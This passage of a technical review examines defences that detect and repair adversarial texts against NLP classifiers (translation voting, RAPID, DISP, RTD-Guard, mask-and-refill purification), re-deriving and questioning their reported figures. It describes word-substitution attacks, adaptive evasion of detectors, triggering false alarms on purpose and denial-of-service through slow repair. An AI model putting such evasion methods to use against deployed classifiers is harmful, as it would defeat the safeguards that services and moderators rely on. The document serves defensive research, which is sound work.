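The system runs every rewording through the detector and discards those it flags. Both networks necessarily give each remaining rewording the same label, which counts as one vote. To decide when to stop collecting votes, Dong and colleagues used the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s that checks the evidence after every observation and stops once it is strong enough. A fixed number of votes would be too many for easy texts and too few for hard ones.

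For each label, the test compares two hypotheses about the share of rewordings that carry it. One puts the share at *p*₀ or more, the other at *p*₁ or less. Both come from a confidence threshold ρ and a margin σ, with *p*₀ = ρ + σ and *p*₁ = ρ − σ. After *k* votes, *z* of them for the label, the test computes

Λ = *p*₁ᶻ(1 − *p*₁)ᵏ⁻ᶻ / [*p*₀ᶻ(1 − *p*₀)ᵏ⁻ᶻ]

The test accepts the label if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α) and permanently rejects it if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, where α and β bound the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting it. If Λ is between these limits, the test continues with another vote.

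The main experiments use α = β = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.16, so *p*₀ = 0.96, *p*₁ = 0.64, and the limits are 1/9 and 9. Each vote for the label multiplies Λ by 0.64/0.96, or two thirds, and each vote against multiplies it by 0.36/0.04, or 9. Five votes in favour bring Λ down to 0.13 and a sixth brings it to 0.088, which is below 1/9, so the test accepts a label after six unanimous votes. One vote against cancels more than five votes in favour, so the label then needs eleven votes out of twelve. With two votes against, it needs 17 out of 19, and the test rejects the label if both come before the sixth vote in favour.

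The rule is stricter than a majority vote. On average, Λ falls towards acceptance only if the label wins more than about 84% of the votes, and otherwise rises towards rejection. If each vote independently had a 72% chance of going to the correct label, the test would accept that label only about one time in five. With an 85% chance, it would accept the label about three times in five.

The test bounds the chance of misjudging how many rewordings carry a label. Dong and colleagues claim more, describing it as guaranteeing that the probability of choosing the correct label is above a threshold. The bound also assumes that the votes are independent, but the rewordings all come from one text. If nearly all of them share the same mistake, the test will accept the mistake quickly.

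### The "Monkey Parking" headline

One worked example uses tighter error bounds of 0.001. The News Aggregator headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" has the label "business". TextBugger changed "US" to "States" and "moves" to "turns", and the classifier then labeled the headline "science and technology".

The detector flagged the altered headline, and the system began translating it back and forth. The test for "business" started at attempt 31, the test for "health" at attempt 51 and the test for "entertainment" at attempt 73. The system rejected "health" at attempt 275 and "entertainment" at attempt 278. By the time a rewording was first classified as "science and technology", "business" had so many votes that the test rejected "science and technology" at once. The system accepted "business" at attempt 627. At the paper's average of 1.44 seconds per translated rewording, the whole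 process would take about 15 minutes.

Most of those attempts never became votes. Dong and colleagues report the logarithm of Λ at each rejection, 8.0155 for "health" and 7.7132 for "entertainment". These are exactly the values for one vote in favour and six against, and for two in favour and six against, if the margin was 0.12 rather than the 0.15 given in the paper. On that reading, 278 translations produced eight votes, and the detector discarded the rest. The final value for "business" fits less well. It corresponds to 23 votes in favour and none against, but other labels had already received votes by then.

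### How many texts it repaired

Dong and colleagues attacked 300 texts per network and dataset with TextBugger's synonym swaps, TextFooler and SEAs (the back-translation attack of Ribeiro and colleagues). They mixed the resulting adversarial texts, about 3,600, with as many normal ones. The detector caught 82% of the adversarial texts made against TextCNN and 83% of those made against the LSTM. Checking only whether the two networks disagreed caught 60% and 65%, respectively.

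They then checked the assumption behind the vote by making 100 rewordings of each adversarial text and counting how many got the correct label. They conclude that more than half did in every case, but their table has two exceptions, both for random swaps on News Aggregator headlines that TextFooler had attacked, where the shares were 38% and 40%. The averages in the table below are well above half, but only ParaPer's is above the 84% that the test in effect requires.

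| | RP | SubW | ParaPer | Autocorrect | scRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings with the correct label | 72.0% | 70.7% | 85.2% | – | – |
| Repair rate, SEAs | 41.2% | 48.5% | 74.6% | 6.3% | 29.8% |
| Repair rate, TextBugger | 68.2% | 63.8% | 84.3% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Repair rate, TextFooler | 48.6% | 50.9% | 72.7% | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| Repair rate, average | 52.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 35.5% |
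| Average repair time | 59 s | 1.0 s | 122 s | – | – |

RP and SubW repaired far more texts than the one in five expected if the votes were independent. The votes on each text are probably correlated, so that some texts regain the correct label under almost any rewording and others under hardly any. The detector may also discard more wrong votes than right ones.

Random swaps did slightly better than SubW's chosen swaps on TextBugger's output, as one would expect if those texts lie very close to the boundary. ParaPer did best everywhere, but its repair rate was only 55% to 57% on TextFooler's MR sentences, compared with 87% to 91% on TextFooler's IMDB reviews.

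The last two columns are for spelling correctors: Autocorrect, an ordinary software package, and scRNN, a neural network trained to recognise misspelt words. Neither is a strong baseline here, because all three attacks mostly put in correctly spelt words. FGWS, which looks for rare words and swaps them for common ones, would have been a fairer comparison. It had been public since 2020, but Dong and colleagues write that they knew of no available tool for detecting adversarial texts.

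Their headline figure of "about 80%" is slightly high. The paper gives ParaPer's average as 79.43%, but that average covers only SEAs and TextBugger. Including TextFooler lowers it to 77.2%.

The denominator makes a bigger difference, because the paper defines the repair rate as a share of all adversarial texts, but most of the printed percentages only work out as shares of the texts that the detector flagged. On News Aggregator, SEAs produced 149 adversarial texts against TextCNN, and the detector flagged 131 of them (88%). ParaPer's printed rate there is 70.23%, which is 92 out of 131. No whole number out of 149 gives that percentage. As a share of all 149, the rate is 62%. The same correction across the table lowers ParaPer's average to about 67%. The spelling correctors' rates for SEAs and TextBugger are already shares of all adversarial texts, so the gap between ParaPer and scRNN is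 smaller than it appears in the table, though still wide.

All these are fixed-set results. Dong and colleagues also tried texts made against a third network outside the detector. The detector caught 89% of them and the system repaired 56%, apparently with SubW.

### One second or two minutes

The detector takes about 10 milliseconds per text. Repair takes much longer, and the time depends almost entirely on how many rewordings the system makes. Dividing the average repair times by the time per rewording gives about 11 rewordings for SubW, 85 for ParaPer and 108 for RP. Eleven is close to the minimum that the vote allows, so nearly all of SubW's rewordings must pass the detector, which makes sense because SubW chooses words that bring the two networks' outputs closer together.

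The abstract, almost unchanged in the published version, mentions repairing about 80% of adversarial texts and repairing in about one second, but no single method did both. ParaPer repaired about 80% but took two minutes, while SubW took one second and repaired 54%. Dong and colleagues make the same mistake in their recommendation for online use, where they say SubW repairs 77%. Generating the rewordings in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

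The long running time also brings back the denial-of-service problem that repair was supposed to solve. An attacker could tie up a service that uses ParaPer by sending texts that only need to trigger the detector, since each would take about two minutes to process.

### The comparison with adversarial training

Dong and colleagues also retrained both networks on a training set with 10% adversarial texts added, half from TextBugger and half from TextFooler. They stopped once test accuracy had returned to its previous level and the network labelled at least 90% of the added texts correctly. The retrained networks labelled 51.9% of the adversarial texts correctly, compared with 78.5% for repair with ParaPer.

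Most of the repair rates used to calculate the 78.5% figure exclude texts that the detector missed. Counting those texts as failures lowers the figure to about 72%, which is still a clear lead. But the comparison is with a single round of retraining on a small share of pre-made adversarial texts. This is a weak form of adversarial training, and stronger forms search for new worst-case inputs throughout training, so the comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

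Another comparison appears to test the systems against live attacks. On average, TextBugger succeeded 72% of the time against the original networks and 68% against the retrained ones. Dong and colleagues report success rates against the repair system of 1.6% on News Aggregator, 28.4% on MR and 6.5% on IMDB.

Those three numbers also appear in another of their experiments, which tested only the detector. They changed TextBugger to choose words that lowered the divergence between the networks, and counted how often its output passed as normal. The detector resisted this truly adaptive attack well. Adding a third network cut the success rates to 0.2% on News Aggregator, 12.4% on MR and zero on IMDB. The choice of networks also matters. When the detector paired the LSTM with a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, the attack succeeded on 43.8% of IMDB reviews, presumably because such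 similar networks make similar mistakes.

An attacker can beat the system by getting a text past the detector, but also if the detector flags the text and the vote then produces a wrong label. The reported rates don't count the second case. Even on ready-made adversarial texts, ParaPer failed on almost a quarter of its cases, and an attack that searched for such failures would probably find more. To measure this, an attack would need access to the label produced by the vote. If every query triggered a two-minute repair, an attack of 357 queries (TextFooler's average against BERT on AG News) would take about twelve hours per text.

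### False alarms when attacks are rare

The paper defines the detector's "false positive rate" as the share of flagged texts that were actually normal. This was 26% for texts aimed at TextCNN and 21% for those aimed at the LSTM. Half of all the texts were adversarial, and both figures would change with a different mix.

The share of normal texts that the detector flags is more useful, because it does not depend on the mix of adversarial and normal texts. For the LSTM, given 100 texts of each kind, the detector flags 83 of the adversarial ones. If these make up 79% of everything it flags, it must also flag about 22 normal texts. The same calculation for TextCNN gives 29 normal texts.

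A working service might see one attacked text in a hundred, or far fewer. This is how the LSTM's figures play out over 10,000 texts:

| Attacked texts in 10,000 | Attacked texts flagged | Normal texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,150 | 1,100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 1,980 | 30% |
| 100 | 83 | 2,178 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 2,198 | 0.4% |

When one text in a hundred is attacked, more than 96% of the alarms are false. If false alarms take as long to process as real ones, ParaPer would need about 77 hours of computing for the 2,261 flagged texts, and SubW about 38 minutes.

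Intrusion-detection researchers have long known this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, however many intrusions it catches. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still flagged about one harmless event in a hundred. Even at that rate, roughly half of a text detector's alarms would be false if one text in a hundred were attacked.

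The false-alarm rate is high partly because of how Dong and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the value with the highest accuracy on an equal mix of normal and adversarial texts, which treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally bad and the two kinds of text as equally common. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a study of image classifiers, rejects this practice because real inputs are mostly harmless, and instead picks a threshold that at most 5% of legitimate images exceed. Mozes and colleagues similarly limited false alarms on text to 1% and 5%, and FGWS still caught between 34% and 90% of adversarial texts on IMDB and between 32% and 67% on SST-2. The attacks and networks differ from those of Dong and colleagues, so these results do not show that FGWS is the better detector, but they do show that a much lower false-alarm rate was possible.

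Dong and colleagues accept the false alarms because a later repair step can correct most of them. They ran this step on 1,000 wrongly flagged News Aggregator headlines for each network. Afterwards, 81.4% had the correct label for TextCNN and 85.2% for the LSTM.

That leaves 15% of the LSTM's false alarms with a wrong label. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacked, and assuming the News Aggregator result holds elsewhere, the system would correct about 65 attacked texts but mislabel about 320 normal ones after repair. Some of those 320 were probably mislabelled before repair too, since flagged texts tend to be hard to classify, so repair would cause fewer than 320 new errors. If all 320 had been right beforehand, repair would add more errors than it removed unless at least one text in twenty was attacked. The clean accuracy of the whole system would settle this, but the paper reports clean accuracy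 only for the networks alone.

### A label that the algorithm rules out

The 81% and 85% are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm as Dong and colleagues print it. When the detector flags a text on which both networks agree, the algorithm adds the shared label to a list of rejected labels before the vote begins, on the reasoning that the text is adversarial and the label must therefore be wrong. This helps when the text has fooled both networks, and if there are only two labels, it leaves only the correct one.

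But if a false alarm involves a normal text that both networks labelled correctly with different confidence, the algorithm throws out the correct label and can only accept a wrong one. Judging from the reported detection figures on News Aggregator, the networks disagreed on the label in roughly a quarter of TextCNN's false alarms and a tenth of the LSTM's. In the rest, they agreed and only the divergence was too large. Unless many of those shared labels were wrong, the printed rule should have produced success rates nearer 25% and 10% than the reported 81% and 85%.

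Perhaps the software that Dong and colleagues ran did not apply the rule to these texts. Their explanation of the result suggests this, since they write that such false alarms only need a rewording with a smaller divergence, which assumes that the shared label can still win. Or the system may return the original text once it has tried all 650 rewordings without accepting one, although the printed loop has no such exit. A normal text would then keep its correct label, but only after about a minute with SubW or a quarter of an hour with ParaPer.

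The answer matters for the main results too. Without the rule, the vote could return the same wrong label for texts that fooled both networks, and the repair rates might be lower. So the good figures for adversarial texts and for false alarms may depend on two different versions of the algorithm.

The later paper *Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the vote but drops the detector. GPT-4o paraphrases, summarises and back-translates each text, the victim classifier labels the three versions, and a vote among those labels decides the final one. Without a detector, the method raises no false alarms and rules out no label before the vote, but it needs three calls to a large model for every text. In a fixed-set test on AG News, RoBERTa's accuracy on TextFooler's adversarial texts rose from 4.7% to 79.1%, and its accuracy on clean texts went from 91.7% to 92.1%.

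## Repair by attacking the text again: RAPID

RAPID depends on its detector even more than Dong and colleagues' system does. When the detector flags a text, RAPID assumes the classifier's label is wrong and runs an ordinary word-substitution attack on the text until the label changes. Yang and Li (2023) report in *The Best Defense is Attack* that this gives the correct label to between 92% and nearly 100% of the attacked texts that the detector catches.

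The figures closest to 100% come from tasks with two labels, where they are weak evidence of successful repair. If a review can only be positive or negative, detecting that the label "negative" is wrong already shows that the right label is "positive". Tasks with four or ten labels are a better test. RAPID does well on those too, but only for texts it has first detected as adversarial.

### One network with three outputs

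Training starts from an ordinary classifier. Yang and Li run BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on each training text and keep all the altered versions, including those that failed to flip the label. They then train a new network (BERT in the main experiments) on the originals and the altered texts together, by minimising

*L* = *L*c + *L*d + *L*a + λ‖θ‖²

*L*c is the usual classification error, on unaltered texts only. *L*d is the error in telling altered texts from unaltered ones. *L*a is the classification error on altered texts only, which makes it a form of adversarial training. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Yang and Li separate *L*c from *L*a so that the altered texts do not hurt performance on unaltered ones. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a BERT trained only to classify.

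RAPID changes the network's weights as well as the input, and some of its resistance comes from the training. Before any repair, the network labelled 32.1% of AG News texts correctly after a PWWS attack, compared with 11.1% when trained without *L*a. On Yahoo, a collection with ten topic labels, dropping *L*a cut the whole system's accuracy under TextFooler from 70.5% to 56.7%.

### How the second attack works

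The network labels each incoming text and predicts whether it has been altered. Unflagged texts keep their label, and processing one takes about 8 milliseconds. If a text is flagged, RAPID runs PWWS on it, replacing words with WordNet synonyms until the network predicts a different label. PWWS requires the suspect label as input, but not the words the first attacker changed.

One SST-2 sentence praises a film for showing that "the idea of women's self-actualization knows few continental divides". An attack changed "shows" to "indicate", "idea" to "estimate", "knows" to "screw" and "divides" to "split". RAPID restored the correct label by changing "screw" to "bang" and left the other three substitutes in place.

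Yang and Li nevertheless describe this as repairing the text's semantics, by which they mean the features that the network computes from it. For 1,000 texts, they found that the repaired versions had features closer to the originals' than the attacked versions did. This is weak evidence of recovered meaning, because the network computes its label from those same features. Almost any edit that restores the label should therefore also bring the features closer.

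RAPID makes three repairs of each flagged text and chooses among them by comparing their feature vectors *H*:

*s*ᵢ = ⅓ Σ cos(*H*ᵢ, *H*ⱼ), summed over the other two repairs *j*

RAPID uses the label of the repair with the highest *s*. With three candidates, this is always the repair outside the least similar pair, so RAPID should usually reject a repair whose label differs from that of the other two. Removing this step lowered the repair rate by 1.7 to 4.4 points on AG News and Yahoo.

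Repairing one text took between 0.6 and 4.6 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, compared with two minutes for repair by translation. Ordinary texts are rarely delayed by repair, since Yang and Li report a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

### Results on four datasets

Yang and Li compared RAPID with FGWS, DISP and RS&V, which votes over randomly reworded copies of a text. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, which is designed to find and replace altered words. BERT's clean accuracy was 94.3% on AG News, 76.5% on Yahoo, 91.7% on SST-2 and 94.2% on Amazon product reviews. The last four columns below give accuracy on the whole test set after attack and repair. The table omits the results for TextFooler, which are close to those for PWWS.

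| Dataset (labels), attack | No repair | Detected by RAPID | RAPID's repair rate | RAPID | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4), PWWS | 32.1% | 90.1% | 95.9% | 92.4% | 68.2% | 71.8% | 83.8% |
| AG News (4), BAE | 74.8% | 57.6% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 86.9% |
| Yahoo (10), PWWS | 5.7% | 87.3% | 92.5% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 57.2% |
| Yahoo (10), BAE | 27.5% | 82.5% | 96.3% | 73.1% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 62.3% |
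| SST-2 (2), PWWS | 23.4% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 89.9% | 35.3% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| SST-2 (2), BAE | 35.2% | 79.0% | 99.3% | 89.8% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 43.7% |
| Amazon (2), PWWS | 15.6% | 97.3% | 99.99% | 94.4% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Amazon (2), BAE | 44.0% | 80.6% | 99.99% | 93.9% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 65.0% |

RAPID has the best result in every row, mostly by a wide margin, but its reported figures are inconsistent with each other. On AG News, for example, BAE flipped the labels of 19.5 texts in every 100. If the detector caught 57.6% of those and repair succeeded on 96.3% of the ones it caught, about 10.8 texts would regain their label, and accuracy would rise from 74.8% to 85.6%. The paper reports 93.6%. Even if RAPID had also corrected every text that BERT got wrong before the attack, accuracy would have reached only 91.3%.

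If 96.3% is the share of *all* the successful adversarial texts, the calculation gives exactly 93.6%. The paper supports both readings, since the discussion refers to correctly identified adversarial texts while the formula counts all of them. But if the figure covers all of them, many texts that the detector missed must somehow have regained the right label, and the method as described has no step that would do this. Perhaps Yang and Li measured detection on a harder set that included failed attacks. Or perhaps they sent every attacked text to the repair step when they measured accuracy, in which case the final figures for BAE are several points too high.

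The paper also compares RAPID with adversarial training, which reached only 31% to 64% accuracy across the same attacks and datasets. That baseline looks weak because it scored 63.6% on AG News under BAE, while RAPID's own network scored 74.8% with detection and repair switched off.

### What a two-label task can measure

A successful attack on a two-label classifier always produces the one wrong label. Reversing the label of every flagged text would therefore repair 100% of the adversarial texts detected, compared with RAPID's 99.99% on Amazon and 98.6% to 99.9% on SST-2. RAPID fails to repair a detected text only when PWWS fails to change its label.

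Such failures do help with false alarms, because a normal text that PWWS cannot flip keeps its correct label. PWWS flipped about 83% of the Amazon reviews that BERT had labelled correctly and 74% of the SST-2 sentences, so RAPID might keep the correct label in one false alarm in six on Amazon and one in four on SST-2. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, that would raise clean accuracy by at most half a point over simply reversing the label. Yang and Li don't report a label-reversing baseline, and nobody else appears to have run one.

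Tests of RAPID on four attacks that its detector was not trained on mostly show the same pattern on the two-label datasets. In three of these eight tests, the detection rate and the repair rate are identical to two decimal places (both are 90.48% in one case). In three more, they differ by about three points or less. The gaps are larger in the remaining two.

When a classifier has more than two labels, detecting an adversarial text rules out the predicted label but leaves several others. Choosing among them at random would be right one time in three on AG News and one time in nine on Yahoo. RAPID's repair rates were 96% to 97% on AG News and 92% to 96% on Yahoo, so the second attack clearly helps identify the correct label.

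Random guessing is too weak a baseline, however. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary should usually leave the true label ranked second, so a defender could often recover it by returning the second-ranked label without changing the text. PWWS may be doing much the same thing, since it lowers the top label's score until the next label overtakes it. Testing the second-ranked label as a baseline on Yahoo would show how much the rewording adds and would take very little compute, but this test also seems to be missing from the literature.

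### Attacks the detector had not seen

The four unfamiliar attacks were PSO, IGA, DeepWordBug and CLARE. PSO and IGA search over many combinations of word swaps, DeepWordBug misspells words, and CLARE uses a language model to rewrite parts of the text. The detector caught 68% to 95% of the texts from the first three attacks but only 60% to 65% of those from CLARE. Accuracy after repair under CLARE was 64.8% on AG News, 52.5% on Yahoo, 65.3% on SST-2 and 62.9% on Amazon, still far above the 3% to 8% that BERT scored without repair.

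Almost all of the shortfall comes from detection. On AG News, RAPID detected 62.8% of CLARE's texts and repaired 61.5%. On Yahoo the figures were 64.9% and 62.4%. If both are shares of all the adversarial texts, as they seem to be here, RAPID found the right label for at least 96% of what it caught, even with ten labels to choose from. (The final accuracies for PSO deserve less trust. The one for Yahoo is 87.8%, eleven points above BERT's accuracy on unattacked texts.)

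Some of the misses on CLARE may not be errors, because readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues often did not give CLARE's texts their original label.

Yang and Li also had ChatGPT-3.5 write 100 adversarial texts for each dataset. RAPID handled 61% to 82% of them correctly, while RS&V handled 37% to 59% correctly.

The detector's oddest failure was on BAE, an attack it had been trained on. It caught only 57.6% of BAE's texts on AG News. A likely cause is that BAE uses BERT to choose its substitutes, so they look natural to a detector built on BERT. With DeBERTa, a later network, detection rose to 90.2%. Yang and Li instead attribute the failure to the lack of news in BERT's original training data, but this is less likely because the same detector caught 90% of the PWWS and TextFooler texts on the same news items. The adversarial-training term may also have lowered detection. Without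 it, the BERT detector caught 83.2% of BAE's AG News texts, though it did worse on the other two attacks.

### How far detection limits repair

DISP had already run into this limit in 2019. It uses one BERT network to detect which words an attacker has altered, then blanks them out. For each blank, a second BERT network uses the two words on either side to predict a vector of 300 numbers for the missing word, and DISP fills in the word whose vector is nearest. The replacement only has to be close enough in meaning for the classifier, so it can differ from the original word.

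Zhou and colleagues tested DISP against fairly weak attacks. They made 50 random variants of each text and kept one that changed the model's prediction, if any did. When the variants replaced words with others that had similar word vectors, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.3% to 65.6%, and DISP raised it to 77.8%.

They then tried a version that restored the original word wherever the detector flagged one. Accuracy rose only to 79.2%. The other 13 points were lost because the detector missed altered words. It found 55% of them, and about half of the words it flagged had never been altered.

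Bad replacements can also do harm. An attack misspelt several words in a sentence calling a film a "painfully funny" ode to bad behaviour. DISP replaced the garbled "funny" with "silly", and the classifier's prediction was wrong.

Finding the exact words that were altered matters less in long texts. On IMDb reviews, DISP found just 21% of the words altered by the same kind of swap, yet accuracy recovered from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% for clean reviews. Most of the words it replaced had not been altered. Changing them probably helped anyway, as random swaps do near the decision boundary. RAPID takes advantage of this by checking only whether the text as a whole looks altered.

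### RTD-Guard, a newer detector

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presents a detector that gets much better results without any training on attacks. A standard method of training language networks already teaches the skill it needs. In this method, used to train ELECTRA, a small generator replaces about 15% of the words in a passage with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to spot the replacements. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA's published discriminator unchanged.

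The discriminator gives every token in the incoming text a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens and sends both versions, the original *x* and the masked *x*ᵐ, to the victim classifier. If *c* is the label that the classifier gave to *x*, the detection score is

*S* = (*f*(*x*)c − *f*(*x*ᵐ)c)²

An alarm sounds if *S* exceeds 0.09, which means that the label's probability moved by more than 0.3.

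In one news item about email fraud, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed BERT's label from Science/Technology to World, with a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked most of the substituted phrase, along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the item. BERT then gave Science/Technology a probability of 0.96.

The table shows the share of adversarial texts the detector catches when it is allowed to flag 10% of normal ones. The victim classifier is BERT throughout. TF-adj is TextFooler with the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues set so that readers would accept the changes.

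| Attack | AG News, FGWS | AG News, RTD-Guard | IMDB, FGWS | IMDB, RTD-Guard | Yelp, FGWS | Yelp, RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 98.5% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% | 62.4% | 98.9% |
| TF-adj | 64.1% | 100% | 72.6% | 96.3% | 79.7% | 100% |

RTD-Guard easily detects BAE's texts on AG News, which RAPID's detector often missed. It is also fast, processing 2,444 texts in 35 seconds. BERT alone took 9 seconds, and WDR, a detector with nearly as good results that queries the classifier once for every word, took 384.

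The FGWS results cast some doubt on RAPID's lead over its rivals. Zhu and colleagues found that FGWS caught 91% of PWWS adversarial texts on AG News, while Yang and Li found that it caught 65%. The thresholds may differ, but a better-tuned FGWS would probably have narrowed RAPID's lead.

Zhu and colleagues report no repair rate. Masking alone restored the correct label in the three examples they print, even though one still contained several of the attacker's words, so masking might also work as a repair. They used only ready-made adversarial texts. Because ELECTRA's weights are public, an adaptive attacker could look for substitutes that the model scores as natural.

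Short texts may also be harder. RTD-Guard was tested on news items and long reviews. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so masking five tokens would remove about a quarter of a typical sentence. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) retested FGWS, WDR and a third detector on equal numbers of normal and PWWS-attacked texts, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 89% to 94% on AG News but 56% to 84% on short film-review sentences.

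A 10% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for a repair step that always tries to change the label. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 reviews. RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them and flag 990 normal ones. If PWWS then flipped normal reviews as easily as it did on Amazon, the system would mislabel nearly 800 reviews while correcting fewer than 100. At RAPID's reported false-alarm rate of 2%, it would mislabel about 150, still more than it corrected. With a stricter threshold, it would mislabel fewer reviews but miss an unreported number of additional attacks.

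An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. Rusert found that small changes to a text can make detectors raise an alarm while the classifier's label stays correct. In a system that only alerts a moderator, a false alarm wastes the moderator's time. In RAPID, it would start the repair attack on a text that is already labeled correctly.

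## Repair by masking or replacing words at random and averaging the predictions

A repair system without a detector processes every text, so it avoids missed attacks and false alarms but must not spoil ordinary texts. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, blank out random words in several copies of the text, have BERT fill the blanks, and average the classifier's predictions over the copies. This works well when the attacker has few replacement words to choose from. In a live-attack test on IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.4% to 81.5% when the attack could try 12 candidates per position, and from 2.8% to 51.0% when it could try 50.

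### How the copies outvote the attack

BERT originally learned language by guessing hidden words from their surroundings, so it can fill blanks without further training. The system makes *N* copies of the incoming text. In each copy it replaces some randomly chosen words with a mask and inserts extra masks between others. The mask-filler *F*m turns each masked copy *X′*ᵢ into a complete text, the classifier *F*c labels that text, and the system averages the probabilities:

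*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ softmax(*F*c(*F*m(*X′*ᵢ)))

Li, Song and Qiu use ten copies but do not state what share of the words they mask. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024), a later version of the method, masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies. The probability that an altered word is masked in at least one copy is therefore 1 − 0.7¹¹, or about 98%. On average, however, it is masked in only 3.3 of the 11 copies and remains in the rest.

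Averaging can still recover the label. Take "The soup was admirable and the staff were amiable", where the attack put in "admirable" and "amiable" and brought the probability of "positive" down to 0.47. Each copy keeps both substitutes with probability 0.49, loses one with probability 0.42 and loses both with probability 0.09. A typical draw might look like this (the probabilities of "positive" are illustrative):

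| Attacker's words left in the copy | Copies | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.47 |
| One | 4 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.90 |

The average is 0.57, so the system classifies the text as positive even though six of the 11 copies are classified as negative. Those six score just below 0.5 because the attack stopped as soon as it crossed the decision boundary. If the attacker had pushed them down to 0.2, the average would be 0.43 and the repair would fail. In a live-attack test, TextFooler receives the averaged probability after every query and keeps replacing words until that average crosses 0.5.

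The refilled copies are often worse English than the attacked text. One IMDB review contained the phrase "running out of space on powerboards", which TextFooler changed to "working out of spaces on powerboards". One refilled copy has "working out of them on skateboards". The classifier still gave "positive" a probability of 76% to 81% on the four refilled copies that the paper prints.

### Training the mask-filler and the classifier together

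One BERT network can do both jobs, with one output layer for filling masks and another for labels. Li, Song and Qiu train it on each text *X* with label *y*, together with a masked version *X′*, by minimising the sum of two errors:

*L*c = *L*(*F*c(*X′*), *y*) + *L*(*F*c(*X*), *y*)

*L*m = *L*(*F*m(*X′*), *X*)

The first trains the network to classify texts with masked words, and the second trains it to replace the masks with words typical of the task.

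An optional further step adds a small disturbance δ to the word vectors of the masked text. The training program computes *g*, the direction in which the two errors rise fastest, and moves δ that way:

δ ← Π(δ + α*g*/‖*g*‖)

α is the step size (0.1), and Π shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds 0.2. After several steps, the program updates the weights so that the network can still restore the original text from the disturbed one. This is a form of adversarial training, although it needs no list of the attacker's synonyms. All the main results include it, so the 81.5% and the 51.0% come from combining repair with adversarial training.

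Li, Song and Qiu also tested the parts of their method separately, on 100 IMDB reviews with 12 candidate words per position. Undefended BERT classified 10% of those reviews correctly under the TextFooler attack.

| Training | Ten copies | One copy | One copy, no inserted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, untuned mask-filler | 72% | 20% | 11% |
| Joint training | 76% | 45% | 29% |
| Joint training with disturbances | 86% | 63% | 42% |

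With 100 reviews, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gap between 72% and 76% could easily be chance. The gain from using ten copies is much too large to be chance. Most of the protection therefore did not require adversarial training.

A single copy probably does so badly because TextFooler sends hundreds of queries and stops at the first wrong label. If each query draws new masks, one unlucky draw is enough for the attack to succeed. With one masked and refilled copy, the ordinary networks mislabelled 13% of unattacked reviews. Using ten copies makes unlucky draws rarer, and clean accuracy returned to 94%.

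Using more than ten copies brought no further improvement. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that averaging over more copies gives the attack steadier scores, which help it tell slightly better substitutes from slightly worse ones. If so, some of the measured robustness comes from noise in the attacker's feedback, and an adaptive attacker could remove much of that noise by submitting each wording several times and averaging the answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed report in their 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, that nobody had yet published an adaptive attack that works through the purifier, either for this system or for MaskPure.

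### Why 50 candidates do so much more damage than 12

The table gives accuracy under live attack. BERT-ATTACK used 48 candidates where TextFooler used 50.

| Dataset and system | No attack | TextFooler, K = 12 | TextFooler, K = 50 | BERT-ATTACK, K = 12 | BERT-ATTACK, K = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 94.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 18.5% | 3.2% |
| IMDB, BERT with purification | 93.0% | 81.5% | 51.0% | 76.7% | 44.5% |
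| AG News, BERT | 92.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 34.3% | 14.1% |
| AG News, BERT with purification | 90.6% | 61.5% | 34.9% | 49.7% | 22.5% |

Part of the damage comes from giving the attacker more substitutes to choose from. The most harmful of 50 candidates usually does more damage than the most harmful of 12. Ten replaceable words also allow 13¹⁰ versions of a text at K = 12 and 51¹⁰ at K = 50, nearly a million times as many. Masking removes the same share of the attacker's words in both cases, so if each surviving word does more harm, the averaged prediction is more likely to be wrong.

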